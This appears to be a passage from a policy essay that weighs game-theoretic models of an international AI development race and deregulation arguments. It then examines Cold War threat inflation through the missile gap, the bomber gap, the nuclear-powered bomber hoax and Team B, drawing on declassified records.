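Suppliers also make claims about what the rival intends and what a country would lose by coming second. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, shows how such claims could change a government's choice. In its model, two countries each decide whether to develop human-level AI carefully or to accelerate. If either accelerates, the model lowers both countries' payoffs to represent the added risk.

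Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 70, that the added risk costs 10, and that a country accelerating alone has a 70% chance of being first. If both are careful, each expects 85. A country that accelerates alone expects 81, so neither has a reason to start. Now suppose both governments come to believe that second place is worth only 20. If both are careful, each expects 60, but accelerating alone brings 66. Both therefore accelerate, and each expects 50. The only assumption that changed is how bad the governments think it would be to lose.

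Even when second place is worth 70, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, with a payoff of 75 rather than 69. This is partly because the model assumes that once one country accelerates, both bear the full risk, even if the careful country wins. A second racer therefore adds no danger. If it did, restraint would look better.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good, and note that the model may also fit countries. In the version most relevant to the race narrative, each firm would like to stop if the other stops too, but suspects the other may be a kind that never stops. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, endless racing becomes unlikely between two firms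 that are both willing to stop if the other does. Telling each side that the other will never slow down could therefore do harm even if nobody exaggerates the other's capability. Slow news has a similar effect, because a firm gains little from stopping if its rival takes too long to notice.

Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

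How much one side could achieve alone depends on how the other responds. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly in response, and a rule for everyone works much better. Three racing labs take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, while the common rule that best serves their joint interests would extend that to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The 18 months and 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the result is only an illustration of how much coordination could matter. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord that six companies, including Nvidia, signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab would still gain as much from going faster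 as before.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that rivalry can cause premature releases, but that firms may instead hold back to learn from a rival's experience. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and finds that self-interest could lead both to a moratorium if uncontrolled AI would do enough harm.

### When giving up regulation pays

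*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) sets the race metaphor aside and asks whether dropping safety rules would deliver the security that supporters promise. Abiri argues that it would do so only if three claims were true, and he rejects all three: that the resulting lead would last, that the rules slow innovation substantially, and that the extra speed would add more to national security than the lost oversight would take away.

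Abiri points out that AI capabilities spread quickly, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, who copy and reverse-engineer the leader's work. If a lead lasts only six months, deregulation gains little, but a rule that causes a six-month delay could erase the lead. And if AI research is about to accelerate sharply, even a temporary lead may be enough to matter.

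Whether the second premise holds depends on the rule. Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty, though he notes that much of the research on this concerns environmental rules. A review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which suggests they do little harm but not that they speed firms up. Labs can also do more safety work without slowing research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a lab that moves computing power from serving paying customers to safety. New capabilities arrive on the same dates, and in the scenario where the risk of catastrophe starts at 75%, it falls to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the period. A model seller would dislike a rule requiring this, but couldn't fairly object that it gives China the lead.

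The third premise is the hardest to judge. Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spread the means to make biological weapons later, and eventually lead to the release of systems that nobody can control. The main reply is that falling behind a less careful rival is also a safety risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a version of this reply as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. That result is almost automatic, because the formula has no term for the harm that an unsafe system would do to its owner.

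A fairer test includes both dangers. Suppose an American developer works at a safety level of 0.4 and its rival at 0.1, that the winner's safety sets the chance of disaster as in Armstrong's model, and that the American has a 90% chance of winning. The overall chance of disaster is 63%. A new rule raises the American's safety to 0.6 but slows it down. The rule still reduces the chance of disaster as long as the American's chance of winning stays above 54%. If the rival is just as careful as the unregulated American, the rule reduces the danger however much it slows the American down. The reply to Abiri therefore needs evidence that the rival is less careful and that the rule costs a good deal of the lead. (The sum leaves out whatever else Americans would lose if a careful rival won.)

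Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing carries three risks. The United States could start a race and lose it. A race could also lead to war, by encouraging armed forces to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and by making each side fear that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Developers in a hurry could lose control of systems far more intelligent than people. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so an American effort to get there first might prompt China to compete.

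They also point out that AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measurements are imprecise and often fail to capture what they are meant to. Two governments could look at the same systems and each believe itself ahead, or each believe itself about to fall behind.

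## The missile gap in declassified records

Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies tracked Soviet missile tests by radar and radio but had almost no way to learn how many ICBMs were ready to fire. Military officers, a senator and a missile company executive all had views on the number, and the government kept notes of what they said. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, compiled by Bird and Bird for the CIA, collects many of these records. It also includes two accounts of the affair, a formerly secret one by CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter and one by the journalist Fred Kaplan that is much more critical of the air force.

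### An executive visits the CIA

In late July 1958, CIA director Allen Dulles briefed Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, on Soviet missiles. Symington had been secretary of the air force under President Truman and was preparing to run for president. After the briefing, he heard that Dulles had badly underestimated the Soviet programme, and on 6 August he returned to Dulles's office with Thomas Lanphier.

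Lanphier was a war hero, a former assistant of Symington's and a past president of the Air Force Association. He now worked for Convair, the company that built the Atlas, the first American ICBM. Andrew Goodpaster, the White House aide whose notes appear in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, described him as "a top executive for Convair" and an air force reserve officer. Kaplan says Lanphier was assistant to Convair's president, and notes that the company could expect a bigger order if the Soviet Union had a big ICBM programme.

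The argument was about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had test-fired. In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington reported that the CIA counted six. One of his own sources counted about 80 flights of 3,500 miles or more, 60 in 1957 and 20 in 1958. His other source counted 55, 45 in the first year and 10 in the second. The first successful Soviet ICBM flight was in August 1957, so 60 long flights that year would have meant about three a week from then on. When Dulles asked where the numbers came from, his visitors said the sources were inside the intelligence system, including the CIA.

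Symington's letter also contained a better argument. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have ten ICBMs in service by 1959 at the latest, and 500 two or three years after that. The United States planned about 100 test flights by the time it had some 64 Atlases in service, so a country with only six test firings, the CIA's count, could hardly be that close to fielding 500 missiles. Lanphier argued similarly from Convair's experience that a missile needed at least twenty test flights to become reliable. He was right that the CIA's test count didn't fit its forecast. The forecast was too high, but he and Symington concluded that the CIA had undercounted the tests.

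Dulles asked Earl McFarland, an air force colonel who chaired an interagency committee of missile specialists, to look for the missing tests. The air force stood to gain from a high count, but McFarland reported within a couple of weeks that nothing supported Lanphier's claim. The committee suspected that Lanphier's sources had mixed in shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union had fired about 300. An agreed estimate of 19 August, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, put the number of ICBM tests at "at least four and possibly six". Howard Stoertz, who took the CIA's notes at the meetings, told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the allegation had worried Dulles and confused people but hadn't changed the estimate. Nearly two years later, the agencies had counted only 25 long flights, less than half of Symington's lower figure.

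Symington took the matter to President Eisenhower on 29 August. The day before, according to a State Department document list, Eisenhower had discussed "discipline on intelligence matters" with his defence chiefs. He told Symington that he had already reviewed the figures with the heads of intelligence. He said that junior officers heard scraps of information, many of them unreliable, and that Lanphier could not know how the agencies had weighed them. He recalled the bomber gap of a few years earlier, when a similar overestimate had led to mistakes in American programmes. He also warned that buying a weapon too early could mean spending years correcting faults that a little more development would have avoided, citing the M-47 tank.

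Eisenhower behaved much like the wary buyer in the economic models. Unlike Symington, he knew about the U-2, a spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and about an American radar in Turkey that watched Soviet test ranges. Nobody in Congress knew about the plane, and Kaplan writes that Eisenhower never mentioned either source to Symington. Because of this secrecy, the people best placed to refute Lanphier's claim couldn't show Symington why it was wrong, and Symington went on repeating the air force's figures.

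### The Hyland panel

Dulles also took advice from a panel of American missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The panel first met in 1954, and its membership changed between meetings. When it met in November 1958, three months after Lanphier's visit, the Soviet Union had carried out ten tests at Tyuratam, its ICBM range in Kazakhstan. The panel expected another 20 to 30 by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15.

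No one on the panel came from Convair, but its members had their own stakes in American missiles. Besides Hyland, they included Albert Wheelon of Space Technology Laboratory, William Perry of a defence laboratory at the electronics company Sylvania, William Pickering of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Charles Irvine of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The other three were senior officers from the missile programmes of the air force, army and navy.

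*Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower*, sent in September 1959, passed on a report by a panel of experts that made the threat look less urgent. The panel found "firm" evidence that the Soviet Union was not engaged in a crash programme. It thought that ten missiles would be ready very soon, but that a force of 100 would probably not be ready until late 1960 or later. It still expected the Soviet Union to want up to 400 or 500 missiles, and thought it could have them by late 1962. The Soviet Union actually had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963, so even the lower figure was more than four times the mid-1963 total.

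The panel admitted that nobody had found a factory making ICBMs or a base for them outside the test range, and called this "alarming". According to the Eisenhower Foundation, a panel memorandum asked for more U-2 flights along the railways near Polyarnyy Ural, in northern Russia, where analysts thought there might be a missile base.

The panel thus corrected the forecast's pace, which it could test, but kept the eventual size of the force, which it couldn't. Its members worked for competing firms and services, but a large Soviet force would have helped to justify all their weapons. That doesn't prove that their jobs shaped their answer, because the CIA's analysts, who had no missiles to sell, expected a force of about the same size.

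### The forecasts and the launchers

Stoertz recalled that the agencies mostly agreed until late 1959. They then began to forecast launchers as well as missiles, since a missile without a launcher is of little use in a war, and the agreement broke down. Their August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter judged to support the short-term interests of the individual services.

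The table shows each agency's forecasts. Those from 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and those from 1961 come from Parkinson and Potter, who also give the number of launchers that later analysis established.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
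| Army and navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air force, June 1961 | at least 120 | 550 |
| Majority estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| Army and navy, June 1961 | "a few" | 100–200 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

In August 1960, the air force's forecast of Soviet missile launchers for the following summer was 50 times too high, the CIA's nearly 40 times, and the army and navy's about 12 times. When the agencies estimated the current number in June 1961, the air force's figure was still at least 30 times too high.

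The forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers followed the services' budget interests. The air force, which ran the American ICBM programme, gave the highest figures. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, and the CIA came in between. But all the forecasts were too high, even those of the army and navy, whose budgets would have benefited from a forecast of zero. Budget interests can explain why the forecasts differed far better than they can explain why they were all too high.

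Officials knew about these interests, but this knowledge helped them little. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the air force took the army and navy's figures seriously, partly because both services had an obvious reason to want the air force's rationale to fail. Naval intelligence also had a poor record, having doubted for years that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. It was reasonable to discount the two services' forecasts, but they were the closest to the truth. A buyer who corrects for each informant's bias can still be misled if all of them share an error.

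Stoertz knew many of the officers and thought most of them believed what they said. The agencies were all trying to explain why the Soviet Union had paused its ICBM tests after a burst of successes. The air force thought the Soviet Union was getting ready to deploy the missile. The CIA thought the programme was in some difficulty, and the army and navy thought that if nobody could find deployed missiles, there probably weren't any. Stoertz said that an officer who had spent his career building up American bombers and missiles found it natural that any large country would do the same. He thought the air force held on to its view too long but wasn't lying.

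Some officers claimed more than the thin evidence could honestly support. At the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, intelligence officers gave briefings on Soviet missiles hidden in barns and medieval monasteries. This is close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann lists among the marks of threat inflation. The officers assumed that the Soviet Union had the missiles, so they took the failure to find them as a sign of how well they were hidden.

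The air force's figures also circulated more widely than the others. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving its annual estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, the research institute whose studies shaped much American thinking about nuclear war. RAND's analysts then got their figures from the air force, their main sponsor, and most of them didn't know that other agencies disagreed. To be careful, they tested their conclusions against Soviet attacks with only 150 or 250 missiles, but they had no way of knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

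### How the agencies corrected the estimate

Lower forecasts caused trouble for the officials who presented them. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new defence secretary, told Congress that there was no missile gap and explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Democrats suspected a trick. Stoertz recalled Symington saying that someone had cooked the intelligence books so that the budget books would balance. Eisenhower did want to hold down military spending, so he too had an interest in what the forecasts said.

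Dulles faced hostile questions from two Senate committees on 29 January. He left angry and ordered the agencies to re-examine the evidence. A small group from the army, navy, air force, CIA and National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began work in February. According to the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by one of its analysts, the group reported in April that Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. The estimate then in force predicted 35 missiles on launchers by that summer.

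The group spent much of its time getting the air force's evidence. The air force kept a long list of suspected missile sites and had briefed senior officials from it without showing the specialists the supporting data. McFarland had to make a formal request to his own service before it handed over the list. Of about 95 places, the group confirmed one, Tyuratam, classed four as possible, left twelve undecided, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out. A permanent group under an air force major later reviewed the suspected sites again, at about six a day.

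The failure to find deployed missiles should have brought the forecasts down sharply, but it didn't. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an estimate from the spring of 1960, reported that an exhaustive search had found no ICBM unit or launch site beyond the test range. It still concluded that the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs in quantity, because the tests had mostly gone well and become more frequent, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had said that production was beginning. Three months later, the CIA forecast 400 launchers by mid-1963.

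Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts could not rule out missiles in the rest. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers for Soviet deployment. He felt that he had no choice, because the ICBM was the one threat for which the United States had no answer and military planners needed a figure. His note is in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which also contains a review that Stoertz wrote in 1968.

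Better evidence came from satellites. Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, before it could photograph the suspected sites in the north, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. In August the secret Corona satellite programme returned its first film, on its fourteenth attempt. That mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. A second successful mission in December photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk. As coverage improved during 1961, analysts could see that one suspected site after another had no missiles or was still under construction.

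In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was bluffing. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was an excellent space rocket but a poor weapon, because its fuel could not be stored inside the missile and it needed enormous launch facilities. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. American analysts had watched the tests continue and assumed that a large deployment would follow.

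The Hyland panel met again in early September 1961 and found no more than 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September a new NIE put the number at 10 to 25 and projected little increase in the following months. Even this range was somewhat too high. The air force dissented again, predicting a faster and larger build-up, and some of its officers argued for years afterwards that hundreds of launchers might be hidden. Four days after the estimate appeared, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the missile gap, leaked its main finding in *The Washington Post*.

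The correction came nearly four years after the first large overestimate. In the meantime, Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and very narrowly won the presidency. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false alarm influenced the election and set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War. The NSA's analyst was more forgiving of Kennedy, because he thought Kennedy had only repeated what the intelligence agencies believed at the time.

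### What the United States bought

The American build-up began before the correction and continued after it. The Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. In August 1958, according to Symington, the United States planned to have 24 ICBMs by 1960 and 120 to 130 by 1962, but had no firm plans for the Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile then in development. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for enough factory capacity to build Minutemen twice as fast.

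The first Minutemen went on alert in October 1962, a year after the NIE that dispelled the supposed missile gap. The force reached 1,000 missiles in 1967, by which time the navy also had 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. According to Bird and Bird, the United States was ahead in deployed ICBMs by 1961 and had probably been ahead since 1959.

False estimates can explain some of the urgency of early 1961, but not why the government kept buying Minuteman missiles after that autumn. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 that the United States had been insuring itself against a Soviet build-up, because the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but had the means to build many more. He added that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. Realists make the same argument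 from uncertainty, and it can hold even if a particular estimate is corrected.

There was also a case for Minuteman that didn't depend on counting Soviet missiles. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND argued that what mattered was how many American weapons would survive a surprise attack, not how the two sides' totals compared. In 1961 most of the American force was bombers on unprotected airfields, which a modest number of missiles could destroy. Putting missiles in concrete silos and submarines was a sensible response. Kaplan argues, however, that Wohlstetter relied on the same pessimistic estimates as the people who compared totals.

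The air force accepted Wohlstetter's advice selectively. It favoured spreading its bombers over more bases and keeping some in the air, since both implied more aircraft or earlier replacements. It resisted bomber shelters, which would have weakened the case for the other measures. Kaplan adds that it wanted several thousand ICBMs. It got 1,000 Minutemen, so the government didn't simply buy what the party with the most to gain asked for.

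Kennedy seems to have wondered how the mistake had happened. In the spring of 1963 he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of the missile gap. A Pentagon memorandum from that May is titled "But Where Did the Missile Gap Go?"

### How much of this the missile industry explains

On 6 August 1958, a missile company executive and a friendly senator met the CIA's director in his office, bringing figures that were about ten times too high. Within weeks, the dispute had reached the president. The order of events makes it hard to blame the executive for the missile gap, even though the meeting looks like a clear example of a supplier selling a threat.

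The largest overestimate came first, in *SNIE 11-10-57*, a special estimate from December 1957. It projected that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype ICBMs in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959 and, according to the CIA review, allowed for 500 as early as mid-1960. Lanphier didn't visit Dulles until eight months later, and the forecasts then moved in the opposite direction from the one he wanted. In January 1959, John Eisenhower told his father's staff secretary that the latest estimate put the date for 500 missiles at 1962, or possibly 1961 (*Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*).

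Lanphier's figures probably didn't originate at Convair either. He and Symington attributed them to the intelligence system, and Eisenhower had heard that they came from working-level intelligence officers. Kaplan traces them to air force intelligence, where officers feared that the CIA's low count of tests would eventually lower the forecast and endanger their missile programme. If Kaplan is right, Lanphier was mainly passing the figures on, although his employer would have profited from them. The air force's interests and Convair's are difficult to separate in his case, because he was an air force reservist, a former air force official and a Convair executive. He could have believed the figures in any of those roles.

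Several others also encouraged high estimates of Soviet missile strength. Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA's analysts accepted this as fact. He too had a stake in the estimates, since he gained influence abroad if Americans overestimated him. Democrats needed an issue for the 1960 election, and the air force needed a rationale for its missiles. After Sputnik, few officials wanted to be the one who had underestimated Soviet technology.

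Contractors also helped bring the estimates down. They told CIA analysts how much work it took to deploy American missiles, and the analysts used this to work out what a large Soviet programme would look like. One analyst, Roland Inlow, calculated that the forecast force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, along with many factories. A programme of that size should have left traces, but there were none. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, many of them from industry. It needed their technical knowledge and was unlikely to find it in people with no stake in the outcome.

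Lanphier later claimed that he and Symington had discovered that nobody was looking for deployed Soviet missiles, and that their protest led Eisenhower to send the U-2 north to search for them. Stoertz flatly denied this and said that Dulles had been asking about deployment since 1956. If Lanphier was right, his false alarm helped produce better evidence. The Senate's attack on Dulles in January 1960 certainly did, because it led directly to the re-examination of the suspected sites.

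Convair did not do especially well out of the build-up either. Boeing assembled the Minuteman, and the air force retired the last of Convair's Atlas ICBMs in 1965. But these records come mostly from the intelligence agencies and the White House. They are good evidence that Lanphier had very little effect on the estimates, but they don't reliably show what contractors told the members of Congress who voted the money.

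Convair and the air force can stand in for AI suppliers in the five questions about who profits from a race. Both stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, and both spread the claim that there was one. The claim was clearly a gross exaggeration, but whether it was also threat inflation depends on the date. In early 1958, a forecast of several hundred missiles was a poor guess from poor evidence, and agencies with different interests shared it. The air force's June 1961 estimate of at least 120 launchers is much harder to defend as disinterested, because it came after more than a year of failed searches and several months of satellite photographs.

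The records clearly show whether the government acted at suppliers' urging in one decision, but contain almost no evidence about the rest. Eisenhower heard Lanphier's claim, had better information, and rejected it. Kennedy's government bought 1,000 Minutemen for several reasons, including the air force's demands, McNamara's caution and the real weakness of the bomber bases, and no document shows how much contractors influenced the decision.

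The records offer the least evidence on whether safety lost out to speed. The closest case is the practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise missile attack couldn't catch them all on the ground. Two of these flights ended in crashes that scattered plutonium, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Fear of Soviet missiles was the main reason for the flights, but by the time of the crashes the Soviet Union did have those missiles.

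### Eisenhower's farewell address

In his last State of the Union message, on 12 January 1961, before satellite evidence had settled the question, Eisenhower called the bomber gap a fiction and said the missile gap showed every sign of being the same. Five days later, in his televised farewell address, he warned against "the acquisition of unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex".

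Eisenhower said in the speech that the country needed its new, permanent arms industry, but he warned that so large an industry, together with a large military establishment, would acquire influence over every level of government. People often quote "military-industrial complex" as an accusation of profiteering, but his words "whether sought or unsought" allow for a contractor who never sets out to deceive anyone, and Lanphier may have been one. Stoertz thought that men in Lanphier's position had a vested interest but were also sincere, since they knew how slowly their own programmes were moving and assumed that the Soviet Union's had unlimited money.

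The warning was carefully prepared. Eisenhower's staff began planning a farewell speech in the spring of 1959, and the text went through more than twenty drafts. His chief speechwriter, the political scientist Malcolm Moos, worked on it with Ralph Williams, a navy captain, and the president's brother Milton revised it. In a memorandum of 31 October 1960, Williams proposed the theme of a permanent "war-based industrial complex" and mentioned retired generals and admirals who took jobs in it. Later drafts changed "war-based" to "military". The surviving drafts don't support the popular story that the phrase once included Congress as well.

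After warning about the military-industrial complex in his farewell address, Eisenhower gave a less remembered warning that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". This upset some of his science advisers, who had helped him resist claims of a missile gap. Herbert York, then the Pentagon's director of research, later asked him whom he had meant. According to York, Eisenhower named Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for the army, and Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb.

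## Other Cold War warnings, including threats that were understated

The missile gap is one of the best-documented false alarms of the Cold War, but one case can't show whether such errors were typical. American officers, officials and companies gave many other warnings about the Soviet Union, some when aircraft makers badly needed orders. American intelligence also missed or underestimated several real threats.

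### The war scare of 1948

When the Second World War ended, aircraft makers lost most of their military orders and found too few civilian orders to replace them. *Survival in the Air Age*, a paper for the Business History Conference, describes mounting losses and a real risk that many firms would fail. Most American businesses distrusted large increases in military spending, but the aircraft firms asked the government for help. In January 1948, a presidential commission under the lawyer Thomas Finletter recommended substantial emergency military spending to keep the industry alive.

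In late February, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia. On 5 March General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, cabled Washington that war might come with "dramatic suddenness". On 17 March President Truman asked Congress to bring back conscription and pass the Marshall Plan of aid for Western Europe. He soon asked for about $3 billion more for the armed forces.

The historian Frank Kofsky argued in *Harry S. Truman and the War Scare of 1948* (1993) that Truman, Secretary of State George Marshall and Secretary of Defense James Forrestal deliberately created the scare, partly to rescue the aircraft industry and partly to get the Marshall Plan through Congress. The publisher's synopsis, reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, says that virtually every intelligence report described the Soviet Union as too exhausted to attack. That is roughly right. In mid-March the intelligence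 agencies told Truman that they did not expect war within 60 days. In April they extended this judgement to the rest of 1948, although the air force declined to forecast that far ahead.

Reviewers and historians have disagreed about the book. Kirkus Reviews praised its detailed evidence, while Publishers Weekly found the argument unconvincing. According to History News Network, T. Michael Ruddy accepts the basic argument, but Robert Ferrell thinks Truman was "scared stiff" and cites a letter in which Truman told his wife that war might start within thirty days. If Truman meant what he wrote, he was passing on a fear he felt himself.

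Mrozek (1974), in *The Truman Administration and the Enlistment of the Aviation Industry*, found that the administration pressed harder than either the major aircraft firms or the military to bring the industry into defence planning. This is a different problem for anyone who blames the suppliers. Officials wanted the factories to survive in case of another war. They resembled the official in the formal models who already wants a larger response and whom no seller needs to deceive.

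The scare raised spending only briefly. Truman held the next military budget down, and in 1949 he refused to spend money that Congress had voted for a larger air force. The lasting increase came after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950.

### The bomber gap

In 1954 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The following year, Soviet pilots flew what were probably the same ten Bison jet bombers past a Moscow reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought they had seen at least 20 aircraft, and analysts assumed that there could be 40 because some of any air force's planes are always under repair. In March 1956 the agencies forecast 400 Bisons by mid-1959, plus 300 Bears, a propeller-driven heavy bomber. They admitted that they weren't confident in these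 numbers and that the Soviet Union might decide to concentrate on missiles.

General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, was less cautious. He told a Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington that the Soviet Union would have twice as many Bisons as the United States had B-52s. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1956) reported that LeMay wanted another $3.8 billion, even though the administration had just raised planned B-52 production to 20 a month. Boeing would get the orders for the aircraft, which would go to LeMay's command. Defence Secretary Charles Wilson thought the extra money unnecessary, but Congress added about $900 million.

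U-2 spy planes first flew over the Soviet Union that July. The air force believed that almost 100 Bisons were in service, but the photographs showed none at any of nine long-range bomber bases. The White House then turned down air force requests for more B-52s, but it couldn't explain why because the U-2 was secret. When the CIA lowered its figures in November, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the change to save money.

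The agencies lowered their forecasts in steps. In 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959, but by the end of 1958 they expected only 100 to 150, according to a White House comparison by John Eisenhower. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. The March 1956 forecast was therefore at least about five times too high, and correcting it took two to three years. Boeing eventually built 744 B-52s.

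LeMay's interests help explain how hard he pushed, but not the original mistake. The CIA's analysts had expected the Soviet Union to follow the American path, from copies of the wartime B-29 to a large jet bomber fleet, and the air display seemed to confirm this. Soviet leaders instead put their money into missiles, so the missile gap began while the false alarm about bombers was still being corrected.

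### The nuclear-powered bomber

The United States began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946. By the late 1950s General Electric and Convair were developing a bomber for the air force, while Pratt & Whitney worked on an engine for the navy. Time magazine put the cost at about $100 million a year. Between 1955 and 1957 the air force carried a small reactor on 47 flights of a modified bomber to test radiation shielding, but no American reactor powered an aircraft in flight.

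On 1 December 1958 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* announced that the Soviet Union was already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. It printed dimensions and drawings, and claimed that foreign observers had seen the plane over Moscow. An accompanying editorial, *The Soviet Nuclear-powered Bomber* (1958), complained of the American programme's "financial starvation". Denis Chavez, who chaired the Senate's military appropriations subcommittee, promptly offered President Eisenhower all the money he wanted for a nuclear aircraft, according to the news report *Atom-Powered Bomber*. In another report, *American Work*, a General Electric engineer told reporters that his company was working on the same type of engine as the Soviet one and had proved it workable.

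There was no such Soviet bomber. Garthoff (2016), a former CIA analyst, compared the article with the declassified estimates and concluded that its source or sources had invented most of it to win support for the American programme. The article's drawings showed a real aircraft, the Bounder, which had ordinary engines and had not yet flown. The museum organisation Ingenium found that General Electric's nuclear aircraft department had prepared a briefing for officials on 7 and 8 November, three weeks before the article, with strikingly similar drawings labelled as a Soviet nuclear-powered plane. The resemblance doesn't prove that the company supplied the story, since nobody has publicly identified the magazine's source.

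Eisenhower denied the report within ten days. The following summer John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that he knew of nobody in the government with dependable information about the Soviet programme. *Aviation Week*'s editor replied to critics that whether the plane had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point", because the United States was falling behind.

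Air force intelligence had made similar claims in secret. It repeatedly dissented from the agencies' joint estimates, first suggesting that a Soviet prototype might already be flying and later predicting that a few bombers would be operational by the mid-1960s. Garthoff found that the estimates changed more with the state of the American programme than with the scarce evidence about the Soviet one. Until Washington cancelled its own project, some officials were reluctant to give up the idea of a Soviet rival, which helped to justify the American effort.

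The Soviets did have a programme, which American work had encouraged. Soviet intelligence learned of a successful shielding flight in December 1955 and took it as a step towards an American nuclear bomber, and Soviet scientists then revived their own research. In the summer of 1961 they flew a reactor in a modified Bear, again without using it for propulsion. They abandoned the programme soon afterwards.

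The article's effect on spending is hard to determine. The magazine's later account, Aviation Week's *1958*, describes the report as an elaborate hoax that helped to keep American research funded for a few more years. The programme's supporters defeated a plan to cancel it in 1958, but Garthoff doesn't credit the article with this. Eisenhower cut the programme sharply in June 1959, and Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961, by which time it had cost about $7 billion, evidently in 1990s prices. Of these cases, this one comes closest to suppliers inventing a rival, but Eisenhower, who had the most power over the budget, didn't believe the report.

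### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let three panels of outsiders write their own estimates from the agency's secret evidence, an exercise that became known as Team B. One panel studied Soviet air defences, another missile accuracy, and the best-known, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, Soviet strategic aims. Some members had military careers or worked for research institutes with Pentagon contracts, but ideology was the main motive. Pipes and several colleagues believed that the CIA wrongly assumed Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence, and that détente, the policy of easing tensions, was dangerous.

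Pipes's panel expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number that year was 235, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The panel also treated missing evidence as a warning, which was circular reasoning much like that in the earlier briefings on missiles hidden in monasteries. When it found no sign that the Soviet Union had a new way to detect submarines without sound, it suggested that such a system might already be in use.

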